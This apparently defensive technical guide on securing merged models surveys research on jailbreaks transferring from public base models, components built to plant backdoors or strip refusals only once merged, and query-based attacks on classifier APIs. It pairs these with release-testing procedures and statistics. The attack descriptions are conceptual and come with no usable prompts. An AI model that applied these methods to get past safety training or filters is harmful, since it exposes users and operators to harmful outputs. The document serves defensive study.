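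Adjusting the proportions of a merge doesn't reliably improve robustness either. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) describes a method that varies how much each language model contributes and tests the results on text with deliberately misspelled words. For a merge of a general model and a mathematics model, the method reduced the relative loss of performance under attack from 5.0% to 1.1% on one dataset but increased it from 2.6% to 3.8% on another. For a merge of mathematics and coding models, the relative loss rose from 11.7% to 37.1%, mainly because the score on normal text rose from 57.7% to 78.2% while the score under attack barely changed, from 50.9% to 49.2%. Operators comparing robustness figures should therefore ask for the score under attack as well as the relative loss.

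Starting with resistant components looks more promising. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averaged image classifiers that had been fine-tuned from one adversarially trained model to withstand different kinds of attack. Some of the averages were more robust than any of their component models. Shared ancestry also matters. According to *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), averaging an ordinary model with an independently trained robust one ruined both accuracy and robustness. When the two models shared most of their weights and differed only in small adapters, the operator could blend them smoothly and choose how much accuracy to trade for robustness.

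An adapter can also provide the protection by itself. *Elytra* (2025) describes adapters trained on adversarial images with their correct labels, which an operator adds to an existing vision model as a security patch. This would suit a merged model because it leaves the original weights unchanged, but it requires labelled images for every task, and people often merge models because they don't have those images.

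Resistant components can help attackers if their weights are public. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than ordinary ones, because attacks on them have to exploit general features that many models share. Wang and colleagues also found that a basic gradient attack with changes of up to 16 levels fooled ordinary classifiers 79% of the time from a robust surrogate, compared with 6% from an ordinary one. An operator who trains a robust component should therefore keep its weights private.

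## Choosing a base model with shared jailbreaks in mind

Jailbreaks that work on a base model can also work on a merge, much as altered pictures can. Some researchers go further and claim that language models merged from the same public base share weaknesses even when every component refuses harmful requests. If they are right, an operator's choice of base would expose the service to a set of jailbreaks that outsiders could prepare on their own computers and try on every service built from that base.

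There is good evidence that models inherit the weaknesses of their base model, but only limited evidence that merging adds to them. The choice of base therefore deserves more of an operator's attention than the merging formula.

Chat models learn harmful information during pretraining, and developers then train them to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training mostly changes when a model will use that information, and jailbreaks exploit gaps in the training. Fine-tuning a chat model on maths problems has little to do with refusals, so it probably leaves those gaps in place, and averaging several such models should too. In most of the studies below, the "base" is therefore a chat model that has already had refusal training.

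### From a base model to its descendants

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuned models inherit jailbreaks from their base model, without any merging. They took eight chat models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on five tasks: two sets of general instructions, two of coding problems and one of school maths. The attacker had full access to the base model but couldn't query the fine-tuned target. For each target, the researchers prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests, using the base and the four versions fine-tuned for the other tasks. A jailbreak counted as a success only if it worked on both the base and the target.

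The average success rate ranged from 62.6% for descendants of Llama 2 13B to 89.0% for descendants of DeepSeek 7B.

Two other results tie these rates to the base model, rather than just to the attack's general strength. With GCG, an older and well-known jailbreak method, prompts prepared on a target's own base worked better than prompts prepared on unrelated bases. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Llama 2 7B. It predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version it had never seen, so much of what decides the outcome is already present in the base.

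The kind of fine-tuning made little difference to the attack's success rate. The rate was about the same with adapters as with full fine-tuning, and a further round of training on human preferences lowered it by only 5 to 13 percentage points. The attack also worked on models from 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Success rates on the two largest were 52% to 64%, though Tan and colleagues fine-tuned those only with adapters, which change the model less.

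Research on models that read both images and text supports the same conclusion. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that jailbreaks hidden in images transferred only when the attacker had prepared them on models very similar to the target. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) describes an attack that was prepared on a public Qwen2-VL model and succeeded more than 86.5% of the time against fine-tuned versions of it, including some fine-tuned for safety.

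### Families of merged models

In August 2026, Zhe, Tan and colleagues extended the question to merges in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, using six of the same bases and the same five tasks. For each test, they merged three of the five components into the attacker's surrogate and the other two into the target, which gives ten possible splits. The attack prompt is designed to work across many possible merges, so the attacker needs to know the base but not the target's components, formula or coefficients.

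The attack's average success rate over the ten splits ranged from 61.3% to 89.1%, depending on the base model. Without a jailbreak, the same harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time in the main results and at most 4% of the time in an appendix.

Two annotators read 50 of those successes from merges of Llama 2 7B and judged that 34 contained specific, usable harmful content. The other 16 went along with the request but were vague. If that sample is typical, the rate of usable answers for this base is about 45%, compared with a headline success rate of 65.8%.

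Changing the merging method barely helped the defender. On Llama 2 7B, Zhe and colleagues tested six methods in four settings each, using 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit weights, or a watermark on the output. Attack success rates across the 24 combinations ranged from 56.6% to 69.3%. Model Stock, which earlier sections haven't covered, was consistently the hardest to attack, and dropping from 16 to 8 bits lowered the success rate by at most 2.5 points. The choice of components mattered more. Averaged over four methods, the success rate was 75.5% when the maths model was merged with a general model and 43.8% when it was merged with one of the coding models. Nobody has explained that gap, so operators can't yet derive a rule for choosing components from it.

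Six existing defences did little on the three bases where the researchers tried them. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text stopped no attacks. Safety reminders in the prompt, examples of refusals, two kinds of extra safety training and a safety-aware merging method each lowered the attack success rate by 2 to 11 percentage points. The result for one of the two training defences is uncertain, because an appendix gives much lower success rates for it (for example, 42.4% on Qwen 7B, compared with 67.5% in the main results). The researchers also applied both training defences to only one component, and merging then diluted their effect.

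Training the merged model worked far better. One pass over 1,000 of the attack's own prompts, paired with refusals, cut the attack's success rate to between 15.6% and 20.7%. These figures are optimistic because an operator won't have a future attacker's prompts, but they suggest doing safety training after the merge instead of relying on what each component learned beforehand.

#### Equalising the surrogates

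In the main comparison, the new attack beat the best of ten rival attacks by 12 to 33 points, but that lead could have come from the surrogate instead of the method. The new attack used merged models as surrogates, while most of the rivals that needed a surrogate used the base model.

An appendix reports tests on three base models in which three of the rival attacks used the same merged surrogates and a similar amount of computation. GCG improved from 19.8% to 48.4% on Qwen 7B. The new attack still beat the best of these rivals by 24 points on Llama 2 7B, 38 on Llama 3 8B and 16 on Qwen 7B. (The accompanying text puts the lead at 24 to 48 points, which doesn't match those results.) The tests leave out SCAV, which had been the strongest rival on four of the six base models, so the size of the lead remains uncertain.

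GCG's improvement matters more to an operator than the ranking. Anyone can merge public components into a surrogate in seconds, and using such a surrogate made GCG, an old attack, more than twice as effective on one base model.

### Does merging create the weakness?

Zhe and colleagues say in one appendix that merged models inherit the weakness from the base model, and in another that the merging process causes it. They base the second explanation on a test of their attack on unmerged fine-tuned models, where it succeeded only 27% to 51% of the time.

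*One Leak Away* supplies the missing comparison. The two studies have two authors in common and use the same tasks, training settings and success classifier, so their results are unusually easy to set side by side. (For the same reason, they aren't independent confirmation of each other.)

| Base model | Fine-tuned models, attack designed for them | Fine-tuned models, attack designed for merges | Merged models, attack designed for merges |
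|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.6% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.6% | 31.8% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 33.2% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0% | 48.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0% | 42.2% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2% | 34.8% | 74.8% |
| Average | 72.5% | 38.1% | 72.8% |

Unmerged models were as easy to jailbreak as merged ones when the attack was designed for unmerged models. The numbers in the middle column are low because the attack didn't suit its target, so they are little evidence of how safe those models are. Running the attack for fine-tuned models on the merges, and the attack for merges on the unmodified base model, would settle the question more directly.

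Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *When Skills Meet Safety* because they attacked the base and the merge in the same way. Their merges add a maths task vector to a chat model with a coefficient of 0.6. In the table, "plain" means 400 harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, and "attack" means 50 requests tried with six well-known jailbreak wordings.

| Base model | Plain, base | Plain, merge | Attack, base | Attack, merge |
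|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

Three of the four merges were slightly harder to jailbreak than their base. The Qwen2.5-14B merge was easier to jailbreak than its base, but only by eight requests out of 50, which could be chance. Ma and colleagues conclude that the fragility is often "the base's own". Their evidence is limited, though, because each merge contains a single task vector, which makes it closer to a diluted fine-tune than to a blend of several components.

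Merging weakened refusals in one case. Mistral 7B already answered 48% of the plain harmful requests before merging, and adding the maths skill raised that to 65%. With 400 requests, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. So merging mostly preserves the weaknesses of a base model that refuses well, but it may further weaken one that refuses poorly.

### A popular base or a less exposed one

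An operator should compare candidate base models under at least two different kinds of attack and judge each model by its worst result. Gemma-2-9B had the best record of all six bases on plain requests, but six old jailbreak wordings succeeded against it 64% of the time. Phi-4-mini did slightly worse on plain requests and far better against the jailbreak wordings. The order reversed when Ma and colleagues used another attack, GCG, which succeeded on none of the 50 requests to Gemma-2-9B and on 28% of those to Phi-4-mini. They attribute this to GCG working unevenly across model families when its computing time is fixed.

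The published rates can't replace that comparison, because they come from old, small models. All six bases in the study of merged families date from 2023 or 2024, and none has more than 13 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues used somewhat newer bases, with up to 14 billion parameters. A base released in 2026 may have much better refusal training, or it may fail in ways that these attacks don't reveal.

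A base model's exposure to shared jailbreaks depends on who can obtain its weights. Popular public bases are the most exposed, because one jailbreak may work on thousands of services, which makes it worth an attacker's time to prepare. They also offer by far the largest choice of components. Using an obscure public base greatly reduces that choice and adds only a little secrecy, because an outsider can often identify a hidden base from the service's answers and then download it.

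A base model with private weights takes away the attacker's best surrogate. It also rules out public components, so it suits organisations that train all their components in-house.

It is less clear how much protection a different base model gives. Zhe and colleagues found that jailbreaks prepared on merges of one base worked much less well on merges of another. But with the attack in *One Leak Away*, the success rate between different bases was often above 60%. Jailbreaks prepared on Llama 2 13B had an average success rate of only about 37% on descendants of other bases, while those prepared on Qwen 7B worked even better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. The two studies used different attacks, and an operator can't know which kind to expect, so it is safer to plan around the less favourable result.

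Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer an explanation for why unrelated models share jailbreaks. They gave 20 open models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others the model represented most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are two models' complete sets of these pairings, the similarity of the models is

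$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Two models that share 60 of every 100 neighbours score 60/140, or 0.43. The researchers tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. No highly similar pair had weak jailbreak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks.

An attacker can also raise the similarity on purpose. Angell and colleagues trained a Qwen model to imitate a Gemma model's answers to harmless instructions, which raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. Jailbreaks prepared on the Qwen model then worked better on the Gemma model. The training required no harmful requests to the target, so an attacker who can ask a private base model enough ordinary questions can still learn something useful from its answers.

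#### Disguising a public base

Tan and colleagues propose a compromise in which the operator secretly reorders and rescales some of the public base's weights before fine-tuning, without changing any of its answers. In their tests, the attack succeeded 16% to 34% of the time against models fine-tuned from the altered base, compared with 63% to 89% against models fine-tuned from the original.

It isn't obvious why this works. The disguise changes no answers, so any jailbreak that works on the public base also works on the disguised one before fine-tuning. Reordering shouldn't affect fine-tuning, because the usual training methods treat a unit the same way wherever it sits in the layer. The protection presumably comes from the rescaling, which can change how far a given amount of training moves the model. Until the cause is known, operators should treat the disguise as experimental. As with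 a private base, they would also have to train every component from the disguised version, because public components would no longer be compatible with it.

For most people who merge public components, the practical choice is the public base that best resists attack, assuming attackers have a copy of it. Some jailbreaks will still succeed, so the service needs a safeguard outside the model.

### Output filters from another family

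An output filter is a separate model that checks each answer before it reaches the user and blocks harmful ones. The six defences that Zhe and colleagues tested all act on the prompt, the training or the merge instead, so the model under attack still determines what the user sees. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers for this reason, and because an operator can update them without changing the main model. A filter would also catch harmful answers that a malicious component had made easier to obtain.

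Suppose a jailbreak works on the main model 70% of the time and the filter normally misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer reaches the user 7% of the time. But if the filter is fine-tuned from the same base model, the same jailbreak may also work on the filter, and in the worst case the rate stays at 70%. Asking the merged model to check its own answers carries the same risk.

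The studies contain some indirect evidence that filters can work. Zhe and colleagues counted an answer as a success only when a classifier built on Llama 2 13B marked it as harmful, so an identical filter would have blocked every success they report. Filtering would be harder in a real deployment. Their classifier received the original harmful request in clear language, whereas a deployed filter receives the disguised version or only the answer, and nobody had designed the jailbreaks to fool the classifier too.

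Ma and colleagues labeled 100 responses themselves and measured how well two such classifiers agreed with their labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The HarmBench classifier scored 0.78. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter, scored 0.42, mainly because it flagged too many harmless answers. Both classifiers are built on Llama models, so an operator serving a Llama merge should look for a filter from another family, or at least measure how often the jailbreaks that work on the merge also get past the filter.

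## Testing the finished merge as well as its parts

An operator can check every component, find nothing wrong and still release a harmful merge. An attacker who supplies several components can split a harmful change among them so that each behaves normally alone but merging them restores the change. Merging can also weaken refusals by accident. Both problems show up only when somebody tests the merged model.

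### Components that do harm only together

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented an attack called MergeBackdoor in *From Purity to Peril*, a USENIX Security conference paper. They prepared pairs of classifiers, such as one for everyday objects and one for handwritten digits, or one for film reviews and one for news stories. Before merging, the classifiers gave inputs with the trigger the attacker's label about as often as random guessing would, or one time in ten for a task with ten classes. After merging, the combined model gave them that label nearly every time.

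The attack worked on image classifiers, BERT and two larger language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Wang and colleagues used twelve datasets and four merging methods: averaging, task arithmetic, TIES-Merging and DARE, which drops a random share of the weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed close to normal before and after merging. Existing backdoor detectors didn't reliably detect a problem in the separate components, and adding clean models to the merge didn't remove the backdoor.

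*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (April 2026) describes TrojanMerge, an attack that makes the merged model stop refusing harmful requests without needing a trigger. The researchers altered two instruction-following models from each of three families, then sent 520 harmful requests to each model and each merge. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model tested | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
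|---|---|---|---|
| The two originals, separately | 3.1%, 8.1% | 1.0%, 1.9% | 25.0%, 21.9% |
| The two originals, merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| The two altered models, separately | 26.3%, 29.0% | 23.3%, 3.1% | 23.1%, 26.2% |
| The two altered models, merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The rise from 1.9% to 85.4% in the paper's introduction compares a Llama 2 figure with a Mistral one. Within each family, the altered merge was still 61 to 78 percentage points worse than the ordinary one.

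Three of the six altered components gave harmful answers at least 20 points more often than the originals, although the paper describes their scores as comparable. All six also scored 5 to 16 points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. An operator who could compare them with the originals would have had some reason to question all six. However, an attacker can present an altered model as a new fine-tune with no published original, and a harmful response rate of 26% isn't unusual among Mistral models.

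Colluding LoRA, which Ding published in March 2026, does something similar with adapters. According to Promptfoo's *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, an entry in a catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities, the attack worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In one example, a style-transfer adapter and a maths adapter each worked as advertised, and the model still refused harmful requests with either one alone. Once both were merged into the base model, it complied with plainly worded requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful prompts.

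These three attacks work only if at least two of the attacker's components end up in the same merge. This makes them harder to carry out, but the attacker can improve the odds by recommending in one adapter's documentation that people combine it with the other. Accepting at most one component from an unverified source per merge would block all three attacks, provided that the attacker supplied none of the other components.

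It wouldn't block every attack of this kind. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes SMOKE, an attack in which a backdoor becomes active when a single malicious model is merged with a specialised one.

### Settings that weaken these attacks

TrojanMerge's effect depends on how strongly the operator applies the components. The researchers multiplied the combined task vector by a scaling factor, where a factor of 1 with equal weights appears to be the same as plain averaging. On Llama 3, the merged model gave harmful answers to 20.0% of requests at a factor of 0.4 and 81.4% at 1.0. Across the three model families, the damage became pronounced at around 0.6. The attack therefore starts to work at about a common setting for task arithmetic, since a factor of 0.6 gives each of two components a coefficient of 0.3.

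Uneven weights also help the defender. On Mistral, a 60/40 split left the harmful response rate at 84.8%, while a 90/10 split lowered it to 46.9%. When DARE dropped 80% of the weight changes, the rate on Llama 3 fell to 14.2%, but on Mistral it stayed above 63% at every pruning rate the researchers tried. On Llama 3, TIES-Merging gave a rate of 56.0% when it kept the largest tenth of the changes and 88.1% when it kept half. The 88.1% figure is higher than the paper's stated maximum of 85.4%. Where the paper doesn't specify the settings, the researchers searched for the most harmful ones, so an operator who picks settings for other reasons may see lower rates.

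None of this is a good defence. Even the weakest result on Llama 3, 14.2%, is more than four times the rate for the ordinary merge, and lowering the coefficients also weakens the skills the operator wanted. The defence would work even less well against MergeBackdoor, because Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor kept a high success rate whenever the merged model still did its normal work.

The TrojanMerge paper also tests a safety-aware merging method, which uses safety data to choose the coefficients. The method gave nearly all the weight to one of the two components. The paper counts this as a failure of the defence, since the result is hardly a merge any more. An operator might reasonably treat it as a warning, because having to nearly exclude a component for safety suggests that something is wrong with the combination.

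Whether a repair works also depends on when it is done. In the SMOKE experiments, fine-tuning the malicious component before merging activated the backdoor early, and it carried over into the merged model. Fine-tuning after merging instead cut the attack's success rate with the trigger to below 25%. Some repairs were much less effective on models merged with TIES-Merging, leaving the rate above 80%. An operator who plans to repair a suspect model should therefore do so after merging, then test the repaired model.

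### Accidents with harmless components

Whether an ordinary merge weakens refusals seems to depend largely on where the refusals come from. If every component starts from a chat model that refuses well, the refusals are already in the base weights, and there is no obvious reason for merging to remove them. The merges in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* were of this kind and answered none of the plain harmful requests in the main results. The unaltered merges in the TrojanMerge experiments also refused about as well as their parts, probably because both parts already refused most requests.

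The risk is greater when one component refuses harmful requests and another rarely does. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, merged chat models with maths and coding models and tested them on HarmBench. On Llama 3, eleven of twelve merges made with existing methods gave harmful answers at a rate between those of their safest and least safe components, and the twelfth was safer than either of its components. An intermediate rate is roughly what averaging would suggest, but it is still a loss of safety for an operator who was serving the chat model. The chat model gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests, and merging it with a coding model by TIES-Merging raised that to 45%.

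On Mistral, the merge was sometimes more harmful than either part. The chat model gave harmful answers to 54.75% of the HarmBench requests, the maths model to 46%, and their TIES merge to 62%. On a second set of prompts, the rates were 53.1% and 69.6% for the parts and 79.8% for the merge. Ma and colleagues, whose Mistral merge also refused less than its base, tried four merging formulas and got results within 3.5 points of one another. Changing the formula is therefore unlikely to fix a merge whose base refuses poorly.

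*LED-Merging* proposes a method that keeps the weights most important to one skill from interfering with those most important to another. The method cut the Mistral merge's harmful response rate to 16%, far below the rate of either original model. But the merge scored 50.3% on school maths problems, compared with 50.2% for the chat model alone and 75.4% for the maths model. It had lost most of the maths skill that justified merging the models, which a safety test alone would not have revealed.

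The coefficient can also weaken safety when there is only one fine-tuned model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending a chat model back towards its pretrained base. As the base's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new public risk, since anyone can already download the base. That is fair, but it doesn't help an operator whose customers expect the chat model's behaviour.

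A merged model can also keep refusing jailbreaks while losing another safety skill. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreaks and another to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm. All four methods they tried for merging the copies kept most of the refusals, at 81% to 85%. Grading accuracy fell from 77% to 12.9% at best, which is worse than picking a level at random.

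The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they weren't cancelling each other out. The refusal vector was four to five times longer in each layer and seems to have dominated the merge. Choudhary and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting the refusal model's training data to the size of the grader's, which shrank the refusal model's largest weight changes. With one merging method, DARE-TIES, grading then rose to 20%, still below chance, and refusals dropped to 29%. An operator who tested only refusals in the original merges would have concluded that safety had survived.

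### Why a platform should approve fixed combinations

Song and Zheng point out that nobody can test a merged model on every possible input. A platform that lets customers choose their own components also has too many models to test. With 30 adapters there are

$$\binom{30}{2} = 435 \text{ pairs}, \qquad \binom{30}{3} = 4{,}060 \text{ triples}$$

and $2^{30} - 31$, or about 1.07 billion, combinations of two or more. If a release test takes one hour on one machine, the pairs take 18 days, the triples 169 days and all the combinations more than 120,000 years. Adding a thirty-first adapter creates 30 new pairs and 435 new triples, and roughly doubles the total.

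These counts assume a single setting for each combination. If customers could choose any of five coefficients for each adapter, the 435 pairs would become 10,875 different models. Each would need its own test, because in the TrojanMerge results on Llama 3, the share of harmful answers from the same two components ranged from 20% to 81% as the scaling factor changed.

Approving a larger merge because every pair of its components passed testing wouldn't be safe either. A harmful change split among three components might not show up in any two of them. The published TrojanMerge experiments all used two components, but the principle isn't limited to two.

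A platform can avoid the problem by offering a short list of merges that it has built and tested itself. Testing twenty merges takes twenty hours under the same assumption, and a customer who needs another can ask for it. Each approval should apply to one exact file, because approving only the components would leave the merge coefficients unspecified. Combinations of adapters that the serving software keeps separate but applies to the same request also need approval, because their effects add up just as they would in a permanent merge.

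If a platform already lets users combine adapters freely and can't stop at once, Promptfoo recommends first testing the combinations that adapter documentation tells people to use. This is a sensible place to start because an attacker needs a way to bring the components together. Promptfoo also recommends filtering the model's outputs, because inspecting the weights doesn't reliably distinguish colluding adapters from ordinary ones.

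### A release procedure

The component audit comes first, partly because bad components distort the later tests. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, in *Audit Before You Merge*, found that including public adapters with the wrong base version or almost no weight changes inflated the measured interference between skills by about 10 percentage points. The operator should also set the pass marks before seeing any results. After that, a workable order is:

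1. **Freeze the exact weights.** Build the file that customers will use, in the number format that they will use, and record its hash along with the components, formula, coefficients and any random seed. Fix the system prompt and sampling settings too, since they affect the answers.

2. **Run the same tests on the base and every component.** A merge that does worse than its worst part needs an explanation before release. This rule would catch all three TrojanMerge merges and the Mistral merge made with TIES-Merging, but not the Llama 3 chat model whose harmful answers doubled after merging. The operator therefore needs an absolute limit as well.

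3. **Test refusals with and without attacks.** Ma and colleagues compared maths merges of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that looked about equally safe on plain harmful requests. Under six public jailbreak wordings, the Qwen merges gave harmful answers 66% to 76% of the time and the Llama merges 22% to 24%. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model can pass by refusing too much. In the Gemma experiment, the merges refused between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the base.

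4. **Read some of the answers.** Adding the maths skill to Qwen and Llama appeared to make them refuse more often than their bases. When Ma and colleagues looked into it, most of the improvement came from the way the judges had scored copyright requests.

5. **Test usefulness on every component's task.** Llama 3's chat model scored 81% on school maths in the *LED-Merging* experiments and the maths model 79%, but no merge of the two scored above 60%. One couldn't produce answers in the required format at all. Safety scores for a model in that state mean little, because a broken model may give harmless answers to everything.

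6. **Run transfer attacks.** Prepare them on the base, on each public component and on a merge of the public components, since an attacker can hold all of these. For classifiers, count only inputs that the merge got right before the attack.

7. **Scan the merged model for backdoors.** Wang and colleagues name checking the merged model as the defence against their attack. Scanners miss many backdoors, but a scan at this stage can at least examine the model in which the backdoor is active.

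8. **Retest after any change.** A new coefficient makes a new model and needs the whole procedure again. So does replacing a component, even with a newer version from the same supplier.

Changing the number format also alters the weights, though the only direct evidence is fairly reassuring. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, storing merges of Llama 2 7B in 4 bits instead of 16 changed the jailbreak's success rate by at most 1.4 points across six merging methods. That result covers one kind of attack on one base model. A shorter run of the same tests would probably catch a large change, as long as it includes refusals, usefulness and transfer attacks.

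### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the merged model refuses all 300 harmful requests in the test. If its true failure rate on such requests were $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 tests this comes to 0.99%, and $3/n$ is a quick approximation. With 50 clean tests the limit is 5.8%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even a 1% rate may be too high for a busy service, since it would allow ten harmful answers for every thousand such requests.

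The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests with ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the operator has only 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5%.

Comparing models takes larger samples than people tend to expect. If the base fails 9 of 300 tests and the merge fails 18, the failure rate has doubled, but with two separate samples the difference could still be due to chance. Giving both models the same prompts helps, because the operator can look at the prompts on which they differ. Smaller samples leave more uncertainty. Ma and colleagues ran their gradient-based jailbreak on 50 requests per model, and when it succeeded on six of them, the 95% interval for the success rate was 6% to 24%.

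When a platform tests many merges, some unsafe ones can pass by chance. If all 435 pairs had a true failure rate of 1%, about 21 of them would pass a 300-prompt test without a failure. A platform that tests every pair and publishes those with no failures should therefore retest them on fresh prompts.

These limits apply only to inputs like those in the test. An attacker can choose other inputs, and a model that answers 0% of plain harmful requests may answer most of them when a jailbreak is attached. Hidden triggers are even harder to find by sampling. If a trigger is a phrase of two words, each from a list of 10,000, there are 100 million possibilities. Testing 300 different phrases at random would have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding the right one, even if the backdoor always works when triggered. Ten times as many tests would raise that chance to only about 30 in a million,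 so the operator's protection against triggers still depends mainly on knowing who trained the components.

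## Limiting what an attacker gains from querying the API

Attackers can query a service to improve one altered input by watching how the scores change, do the same from labels alone, or collect enough answers to train a surrogate model. These attacks need such different numbers of queries that a control that stops one may have no effect on another.

### What the answers are good for

A classifier computes a score for every class before it picks a label. If the API returns those scores, an attacker can tell whether a small change to a picture helped even when the label stays the same. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, describes the attacker's task as lowering a margin within a fixed budget of queries:

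$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x)$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the score of the correct class, and the second term is the highest score among the other classes. If the moderation service gives a picture 0.80 for "gun" and 0.15 for the runner-up, "acceptable", the margin is 0.65. The label changes once the margin drops below zero.

An attacker who sees only labels gets little guidance from small changes, because most leave the label unchanged. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with a picture that the service already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. The attacker moves it towards the original in small steps, checking that the label stays wrong. Without any defence, two well-known methods need tens of thousands of queries: about 20,000 to 24,000 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 30,000 to 35,000 for Boundary Attack, according to Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing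 Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*.

Label-only attacks can be faster than those figures indicate. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested a faster method called SurFree on small images. It took 146 queries on average, including about 50 to work out what defence the service used.

To train a surrogate, the attacker sends many inputs, records the answers and trains a model to reproduce them. Each transfer attack then needs only one query. How many answers the attacker needs depends on how closely the surrogate has to match the target. Lee and colleagues point out two obstacles: the attacker needs data much like the target's training data, and copying a complex model takes a lot of computation.

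Both obstacles are probably smaller for a merged model because the attacker can start from its public base. An attacker who has one of the components can skip this step.

### Square Attack and its results on merged models

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a score-based attack that works by random search. The attacker adds a random striped pattern to the picture, then repeatedly changes the colours in a randomly placed square and sends the result to the service. The attacker keeps each change that lowers the margin and discards the rest. In the example above, the attacker would keep a square that cut the margin from 0.65 to 0.60 and discard one that raised it to 0.68. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

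The attacker never computes or estimates a gradient, so a defence that only makes gradients noisy or misleading doesn't stop the search.

On three standard photograph classifiers, the attack needed 31 to 197 queries on average and failed on at most 0.3% of pictures. The medians were much lower, at 1, 11 and 24. On the classifier with a median of one, the opening stripes alone changed the label for at least half the pictures. Hiding the scores would not have protected those pictures, because the attacker had not yet used any.

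Gangwal and Sharma ran Square Attack on their eight merged models with a budget of 500 queries (reported only in their appendix). It succeeded 85.00% of the time on average, and at least 80% of the time in 43 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. A merged model behind a public API that returns scores is therefore vulnerable to this attack even if every component is private. An attacker who has the matching component has less need for it, because Gangwal and Sharma's strongest transfer attack changed about 95% of predictions with one query per image.

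The same results include the separate fine-tuned models, so it's possible to check whether merging made things worse.

| Dataset | Separate fine-tuned model | Average of eight merged models |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 90.1% | 90.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 81.2% | 96.0% |
| Satellite scenes (EuroSAT) | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Road signs | 61.3% | 88.5% |
| House numbers | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Satellite scenes (RESISC45) | 90.2% | 77.8% |
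| Textures | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Average | 82.4% | 85.0% |

The merged models look slightly worse overall only because of the road-sign results. Without those, the separate models average 86.0% and the merged ones 84.4%. Gangwal and Sharma report no significance test for this comparison and conclude only that merging can't reliably defend against query attacks.

The samples also seem to have been very small. Every merged model's score on textures is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests a sample of nine pictures, so one picture would change the score by 11 points. The scores in the other rows fit samples of 27 to 130 pictures. The separate models' scores don't fit such small samples, so they probably come from a larger set. The experiment is good evidence that merged models are vulnerable to query attacks, but it doesn't support the claim that merging made them more vulnerable.

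### Returning less, or returning something misleading

#### Labels only

If the API returns only the label, an attacker can't take Square Attack past its opening guess. The attacker then has to use a label-only method, which could take a few hundred queries or tens of thousands. The published counts aren't strictly comparable, because Square Attack limits the change to each pixel and most label-only attacks limit the total change. The attacker can still train a surrogate model on the labels, although each label carries less information than a full set of scores.

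When the API hides its scores, honest customers can no longer set their own threshold or send doubtful pictures to a person. The operator could do that sorting internally and return "needs review" for close calls. But an attacker could then learn which pictures are near the decision boundary, which is part of the information that hiding the scores had removed.

#### Rounding

Lee and colleagues mention truncating the scores as an easy defence against score-based attacks, but they give no measurements. If the API reports scores to one decimal place, 0.80 and 0.77 both appear as 0.8, and the attacker can't tell that the last change to the input helped. A larger change in the score would still show, and an attacker who gets stuck can switch to a label-only method.

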